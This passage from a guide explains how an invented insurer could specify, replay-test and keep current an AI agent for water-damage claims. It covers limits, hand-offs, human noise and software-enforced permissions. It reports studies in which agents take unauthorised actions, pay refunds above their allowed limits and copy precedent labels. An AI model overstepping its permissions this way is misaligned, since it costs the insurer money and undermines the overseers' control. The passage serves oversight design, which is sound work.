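Most gaps appear where one set of answers depends on another. A £3,000 limit that covers promises works only if the agent records what it has promised. Handing off a £4,000 claim helps only if the recipient is authorised to approve £4,000. The complaints manager can explain a refusal only if the file contains the reason. The writer should therefore check each line against the others it depends on.

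Someone who didn't write a given line of the specification should be able to look at a closed claim and tell whether the agent followed that line. "Take care with older properties" fails this test. If two lines conflict, the agent must follow the one that requires it to stop.

In the finished specification below, the source column shows who or what supplied each line. A line from the handler takes effect only after the person named in the next column approves it. The last column shows whether ordinary software or the language model applies the line.

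**Water-damage claims agent (invented), version 3**

| The agent's limits and duties | Source | Approved by | Applied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay or promise at most £3,000 on a claim, adding everything together | Handler's practised limit, checked against files; her written limit is £5,000 | Claims director | Software |
| At most £3,000 in any 90 days for one customer, address or bank account | Handler; project team | Claims director | Software |
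| At most £650,000 in any 24 hours, then stop paying | Ordinary day of £540,000 plus about 20% | Finance director | Software |
| Higher daily total after a storm | Not yet set, so £650,000 applies | – | Software |
| Refuse, or offer less than the customer claims, only on claims of £3,000 or less | Project team | Claims director | Software |
| Three hotel nights; two reminders for a report; no waiving of the excess | Handler | Claims director | Software |
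| Never decide claims for business premises or where anyone was hurt | Manual; handler | Claims director | Software for the form, model for letters |
| Never pay a newly changed bank account or have a kitchen stripped out | Handler | Claims director | Software |
| Hand off if nobody has established the cause | Handler | Claims director | Model answers, software blocks |
| Hand off if the damage is or may be older than the reported leak, unless the customer clearly couldn't have noticed sooner | £900 sink claim; surveyor | Claims director | Model answers, software blocks |
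| Hand off if the floor or joists may be rotten | Handler; cost of past errors | Claims director | Model answers, software blocks |
| Hand off if the customer ignored an earlier stain | Panel split four to two | Claims director, until the policy is settled | Model answers, software blocks |
| Hold an invoice with a repeated number, or from a firm the insurer has never paid, until someone rings the firm | Handler's forged invoice | Fraud manager | Software |
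| Hand off below a 95% chance of being right, measured for each kind of claim | £15 review, £300 error | Claims director | Software |
| Hand off when the customer asks for a person or disputes a refusal | Complaints manager | Claims director | Software for the button, model for messages |
| Send one in 50 of the other claims for review | Project team | Claims director | Software |
| After a hand-off, only send an emergency plumber; late answers go to the deputy manager, then the claims director; take no more such claims once 150 are waiting | Handler; reviewers | Claims director | Software |
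| Store facts, sources, rule, reason, authority and letter before paying; overwrite nothing; keep for seven years | Readers of the files | Head of compliance | Software; model writes the reason |
| Complaints manager explains and corrects; insurer pays | Handler's account of past mistakes | Chief executive | People |
| Duty manager or deputy may pause the agent; only the claims director may restart it | Handler: "Nobody. I just stopped" | Chief executive | People, with a switch |

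Because the last two lines set the claims director's own duties, the director doesn't approve them. The team deliberately included the storm line even though it is empty, because otherwise nobody would notice the missing decision until the first storm.

### When two handlers disagree

The line about ignored stains exists because the handlers disagreed on that point, and the insurer should expect more disagreements. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between judgements "noise". According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, two of them gave an insurer's staff identical cases to judge. Claims adjusters' payouts differed by a median of 43 per cent, and underwriters' prices by a median of 55 per cent. The three also asked 828 senior executives how much they expected expert judgements to vary, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

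The measure divides the gap between two people's figures by their average. Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* gives an example in which one employee values a case at $600 and another at $1,000, a difference of 50 per cent. At 43 per cent, two adjusters whose figures average £1,000 would pay £785 and £1,215.

The exact size is uncertain. Kahneman put the figure for people who assess claims at about 58 per cent in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). Commoncog gives averages of 48 and 60 per cent for two financial organisations. None of these accounts names the company, so outsiders can't easily check them, but every figure is several times what the executives expected.

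Similarly, *Judges matter more than papers* found that differences between judges accounted for more of the variation in research assessment scores than differences between papers did.

The papers in that study, *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), had all passed an initial quality check, which probably narrowed the differences between them. The claims that reach a panel have also been filtered, because nobody argues about the easy ones.

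The invented insurer can measure its own noise by comparing six handlers' judgements on the 12 written claims it gave them. Kahneman explains in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that nobody has to know the correct answers, because if the judgements vary, the errors vary too.

The interviewer should look for inconsistency first, since it can look like a difference of principle. One of the 12 claims appeared twice with the names changed. If a handler paid one version and refused the other, neither answer reveals a rule. The insurer still needs a single answer. For a sum of money, such as the deduction for an old carpet, it can average the handlers' separate estimates. Independent random errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so averaging four estimates halves them and averaging 12 cuts them by about 70 per cent. That is less than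 Kahneman claims when he says that averaging 12 underwriters would eliminate the noise and leave only the bias. The insurer can't average "pay" and "refuse", so the claims director should choose a rule for those claims or have the agent hand them off.

If each handler is consistent but they disagree with one another, the interviewer gives them all the same missing fact and asks again. If they then agree, as they might once they all know the age of a pipe, the specification needs a line requiring the agent to find out that fact. If the handlers disagree about a physical fact, a surveyor should settle it, however senior the handlers are.

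Any disagreement that remains after both checks, like the one over the ignored stain, is probably about values or the meaning of the policy. The claims director should settle it with the insurer's lawyers, after hearing both sides. A vote would make the policy depend on who happened to be working there that month. Until the director decides, these claims go to people who will keep deciding them differently, so the decision needs a deadline.

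### Running the agent on closed claims

In a replay test, the agent decides claims that people have already decided, without being able to pay anyone or write to customers, and the insurer compares its decisions with theirs. The invented insurer draws 300 claims at random from the past three months. It adds 40 known errors, such as upheld complaints and confirmed frauds, and keeps their results separate. It uses the random claims to measure how often the agent goes wrong and the known errors to check whether it repeats old mistakes. Claims discussed in the interviews don't belong in either set, because the team wrote the specification around them.

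The team has to hide the original decision and everything that arrived after it, including the payment, the complaint and any late plumber's report. It also has to stop the agent from looking up similar claims, which can strongly influence a model. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave models a written policy, a refund or claim request and three past cases, then changed only the decisions recorded on the past cases.

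In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game he had played for three hours, an hour over the limit for an automatic refund. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved his request in none of six tries when given three near-copies of it marked "deny", and in all six when the same copies were marked "approve". Across 65 borderline requests, using the researchers' paraphrases of policies from nine real companies and agencies, changing the marks from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. If two flats claimed for the same leak, an agent that could find the first claim might copy its result to the second.

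Old cases can affect an agent's decisions even when the recorded decisions are removed. When Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek past cases without decisions, it approved requests 26.2 points less often after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker beside the deserving cases. The researchers chose requests that DeepSeek found difficult, and the recorded decisions had a much smaller effect, 9 points, when the past cases were near-copies of a different request. An insurer that wants its agent to consult old claims in live use should still run the replay both with and without those claims.

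Mistakes in past decisions can spread the same way. Yao and colleagues tried having a model decide each past case afresh before showing it to the deciding model. With a quarter of the stored decisions reversed at random, this check reduced the influence of the reversed decisions by an estimated 31 to 50 per cent on the planned measure, short of the 70 per cent goal. A supplementary analysis was more favourable, but the checking model also introduced errors.

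The agent should decide each claim at least three times. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes a made-up trading record with a negative price. In three runs, an agent quarantined the record every time but called the tool for alerting a person only once. Comparing only the decisions would have shown perfect agreement. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) therefore proposes reporting agreement on decisions and on the steps taken separately, and accounting for every planned run, including those that crashed. Nobody has tested whether the procedure is worth its cost.

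Suppose that 30 of the insurer's 300 randomly chosen claims exceed £3,000, so the agent has to hand them off. The table covers the other 270. It counts a claim as handed off only if the agent handed it off in every run, because the agent runs only once on a live claim.

| | Agent decided | Agent handed off |
|---|---|---|
| Person decided | 248, with the same decision on 231 | 10 |
| Person handed off | 4 | 8 |

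In the replay, the agent did what the person did on 239 of the 270 claims, or 89 per cent, but it failed to hand off four of the 12 claims that people had passed on. Including the 30 large claims, it handed off 48 out of 300, or 16 per cent. At that rate, it would hand off 96 claims a day, and the random sample would add about ten more. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take nearly 18 hours a day, so the insurer needs three reviewers instead of the two it had planned.

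### Telling the agent's errors from the handler's

The interviewer would need about five hours to read the 31 mismatches with the handler, starting with the four missed hand-offs. For each missed hand-off, the interviewer asks what made the handler stop and whether any line in the specification covers that reason.

The 17 claims with different decisions need more care, because the person may have been wrong. The interviewer can put both decisions into the same format, remove the names and shuffle them. Two handlers who didn't decide those claims then judge separately which decision fits the policy, using only the facts available at the time. They also need the option to answer "not enough information", which the three people who checked Yao and colleagues' cases had. The interviewer reveals the plumber's late report or the result of the complaint only after both have judged, because a handler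 may have made a reasonable decision on facts that turned out to be false, and an agent may have reached the right decision for a bad reason.

Suppose the agent was wrong on six of the 17, the original handler on four, and both decisions were defensible on another four. On the remaining three, the specification was missing something. Each result calls for a different response:

- The team corrects the agent's instructions or adds a trigger, then tests the change on fresh claims, since the agent could now pass the old ones without having improved on others.
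- The insurer reopens the claims that its own staff got wrong. If two of those customers should have had their money, it owes them the money whatever happens to the agent.
- Where both decisions are defensible, the team compares the agent with the handlers. If two handlers agree with each other on only 93 per cent of claims, an agent that agrees with them on 93 per cent may be as close as it can get.
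- Someone writes the missing line. In one of the three claims, the neighbour's insurer had already paid for the ceiling, and no line made the agent check for that.

Six errors in 248 decisions is 2.4 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 5 per cent. If the agent decides 504 claims a day on its own, it would get between about five and 25 of them wrong.

This count leaves out errors that the agent shares with the handlers. The set of 40 known errors reveals some of them, since an agent that agrees with the recorded decision in those cases is probably repeating the error. A surveyor could also examine 20 of the 231 claims on which everyone agreed. These should include several refusals, because wrongly refused customers who gave up without complaining are the hardest to find.

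### The agent proposes and people decide

If the agent asks whether the customer had the bath resealed during a replay of a closed claim, nobody can answer unless the handler wrote it down. The insurer therefore needs a trial on live claims, in which the agent investigates and proposes a decision but a handler decides.

Something similar worked at a midsized construction firm. *Encoding and automating implicit knowledge* describes Kramper, in which an agent drafted the list of what a building project would need and the firm's expert corrected it. On the latest project, 51 of the agent's 63 decisions matched the expert's final version, and the work took 20 minutes instead of two and a half hours. Kramper turned each useful correction into a rule in code, a piece of written guidance or a new test. A person reviewed every change and tested it on an earlier project before it went live, because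 the models approved their own changes too readily.

This is one developer's report on one expert, who saw the agent's draft before finishing the list. Some of the 51 matches may therefore be decisions he would have made differently on his own. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system show how strong that effect can be.

The insurer can measure how much handlers defer to the agent by hiding its proposal on one claim in ten until the handler has decided. If handlers agree with the agent on 97 per cent of claims when they see its proposal first, but on only 90 per cent when they don't, much of the difference is probably deference. The insurer should judge the agent on the claims where handlers decided first.

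Before the trial starts, the claims director should write down what results would let the agent decide alone. Otherwise, a team that has worked on the agent for a year will be tempted to accept whatever results it gets. The director might first let the agent decide burst-pipe claims under £1,000 alone, and keep leaking-roof claims in the trial until the agent has done equally well on them.

### How many cases without a surprise

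Every new kind of failure, such as the neighbour's insurer having already paid, adds a question to the specification. At some point, new claims stop producing new questions, and the team will want to know whether it can stop looking. Li and Zhao give a formula for this. Suppose that each claim has the same probability p of revealing a decisive variable that the specification lacks. The chance that T claims in a row reveal none is then (1 − p)^T. If T claims have revealed none, the team can say with confidence 1 − δ that

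p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/T) ≤ ln(1/δ)/T.

For 300 claims and 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the limit is ln(20)/300, or about 1 per cent. If p were higher than that, a run of 300 claims without a surprise would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

One per cent of 600 claims a day is six, so even after 300 claims without a surprise, about six a day could still depend on something nobody has thought of. To lower that limit to one a day, the insurer would need about 1,800 claims without a surprise. In the invented replay, the run is shorter than 300. If the claim involving the neighbour's insurer was number 212, only 88 claims followed it, which gives a limit of 3.4 per cent, or about 20 claims a day.

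The formula assumes that the claims are independent and that their mix stays the same. Three hundred claims from one storm would break the first assumption, and a summer sample would reveal little about frozen pipes. Fraudsters also change their methods when they find something that works. Replaying claims from before the forged invoices would not have exposed that gap.

Li and Zhao are most concerned about "silence-induced false stability", in which surprises seem to stop because people have stopped reporting them. If handlers report only one surprise in five, a 1 per cent limit on reported surprises allows an actual rate of 5 per cent, or 30 claims a day. If an insurer disciplines a handler for something she said in an interview, handlers may report fewer surprises, which would make the specification appear to improve.

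### Limits in software and limits in words

An agent can reach the right decision and still do something it had no permission to do. In Zhang and colleagues' AuthorizationBench tests, agents succeeded in 6,327 of 6,864 runs but took an unauthorised action in 1,209 of those successes (19.1 per cent), almost the same share as in all runs (19.2 per cent). The insurer's replay should therefore check the agent's decision and every action it took, such as opening another customer's file.

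The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. For each task, they wrote down the user's request, what counted as finishing it and which actions the user had not authorised. The test software did not block those actions, but a simulated user would refuse permission if the agent asked. Making the models reason harder did not make up for the lack of a block in the software.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often. Their odds of overstepping were 40 per cent lower after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software around it, the reasoning effort and the type of work. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when malicious instructions were planted in the material (17.6 per cent). An insurer that tests its agent only against hackers would therefore miss the overstepping that ordinary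 pressures cause.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested what a software-enforced limit adds. Six models dealt with a customer who demanded a $1,200 refund. The support role's limit was $500, and the right response was to pass the request to someone else without paying. Agents that had every tool and only the hints in the tools' descriptions issued a refund in 54 of 60 runs. Agents with specialist instructions responded correctly in 54 of 60 runs in one arrangement and 57 of 60 in another, but nothing would have stopped them from paying the full $1,200. When software enforced the limit, no payment above $500 went through in 60 runs.

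But in nine of those 60 runs, the agent paid the customer $500 instead, which he had not agreed to accept. The software allowed the payment because it was within the limit, so the insurer's specification also restricts low offers.

Stettler and colleagues also tested a rule about the order of remedies. After a service failure, the agent had to offer the customer an extension, then a credit, and could give a refund only once the customer had declined both. All the agents could read the policy. Without software to enforce the order, they paid too early in 9, 18 and 5 of 30 runs, depending on how they received their tools and instructions. With the software, they never paid too early in either of the two arrangements tested. Some agents failed to recover after the software blocked them, so the agents handled the whole request correctly in 24 to 27 of 30 runs.

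The researchers work for Skilder, which makes the product they tested, and they simulated its controls instead of using the live system. But a generic barrier prevented early refunds just as well as the simulated controls did, which makes the result more useful to an insurer that doesn't plan to buy Skilder's product.

A limit belongs in the agent's permissions if software can apply it without interpreting a sentence or photograph. This includes limits based on sums, running totals, the age of a bank account or repeated invoice numbers, and the rule that the agent must store a record before paying. If the agent should never order a contractor to strip out a kitchen, the insurer shouldn't connect it to the system that places such orders. Permissions should also prevent the agent from changing its own limits.

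Some rules can only be written as instructions to the model, such as how to judge whether mould is older than a leak, how to tell whether an angry message amounts to a request for a person, and what tone to use. Even then, software should act on the model's answer, as it does for the lines marked "Model answers, software blocks". Ulan uulu and colleagues likewise found at Siemens that neither code nor written guidance was enough alone. The code lacked insight, and without the code the model produced charts that did not suit the field.

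### Keeping it current after the handlers leave

Some changes require another replay, and others require another interview. A new model needs a replay, even if it comes from the same family as the old one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that two sizes of Qwen3.5 tended to hand off below accuracy thresholds that were 25 percentage points apart. New policy wording or a new payment limit needs the relevant approval and a replay of the claims it affects.

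When a claim goes wrong, the next step depends on Li and Zhao's distinction between a moved threshold and a new variable. A moved threshold, as with mould that appears within days, only needs a correction. With a new variable, such as a neighbour's insurer having already paid, no existing question would have caught the problem, so the interviewer should talk to the handlers again, who may know of similar cases. The insurer should also arrange an interview when reviewers keep overruling the same trigger, when the insurer starts covering a new kind of damage, or when nobody has reported a surprise for several months.

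Li and Zhao acknowledge that deciding between a moved threshold and a new variable is an expert judgement. After two or three years with the agent, the insurer may have nobody left who can make it. Ulan uulu and colleagues observe that when experts are unavailable, work either stops or continues with worse results. Here it is more likely to continue, because the agent will go on paying and refusing claims after the last handler retires.

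The claim files won't replace her, because by then the agent will have decided most of them. A replay on those files would mostly compare the agent's decisions with its own earlier ones. The insurer should therefore keep a protected set of claims that people decided before the agent took over, with the reasons from the interviews. This set will become less useful each year as repair methods and prices change.

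The reviewers also need practice with ordinary claims. If they see only hand-offs, they will rarely see an ordinary wet cupboard and may stop noticing what is odd about a mouldy one. The insurer could give them 12 of the 600 daily claims to decide without the agent's proposal. This would take a little over half of one handler's day, shared among the reviewers, and would also supply new human decisions for later replays. It would be best to start while the experienced handlers are still there to correct the new handlers.

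If the handlers have already left, the insurer can interview those who retired or moved to other firms, and ask a surveyor about the physical cues. It may also find lines in the specification that nobody can explain. Deleting such a line is risky because there may have been a good reason for it, but keeping it forever could mean paying people to check claims because of an old grievance. The claims director could keep the line for now, have people decide a random sample of the claims it stops, and remove it only if they find nothing the agent would have got wrong.
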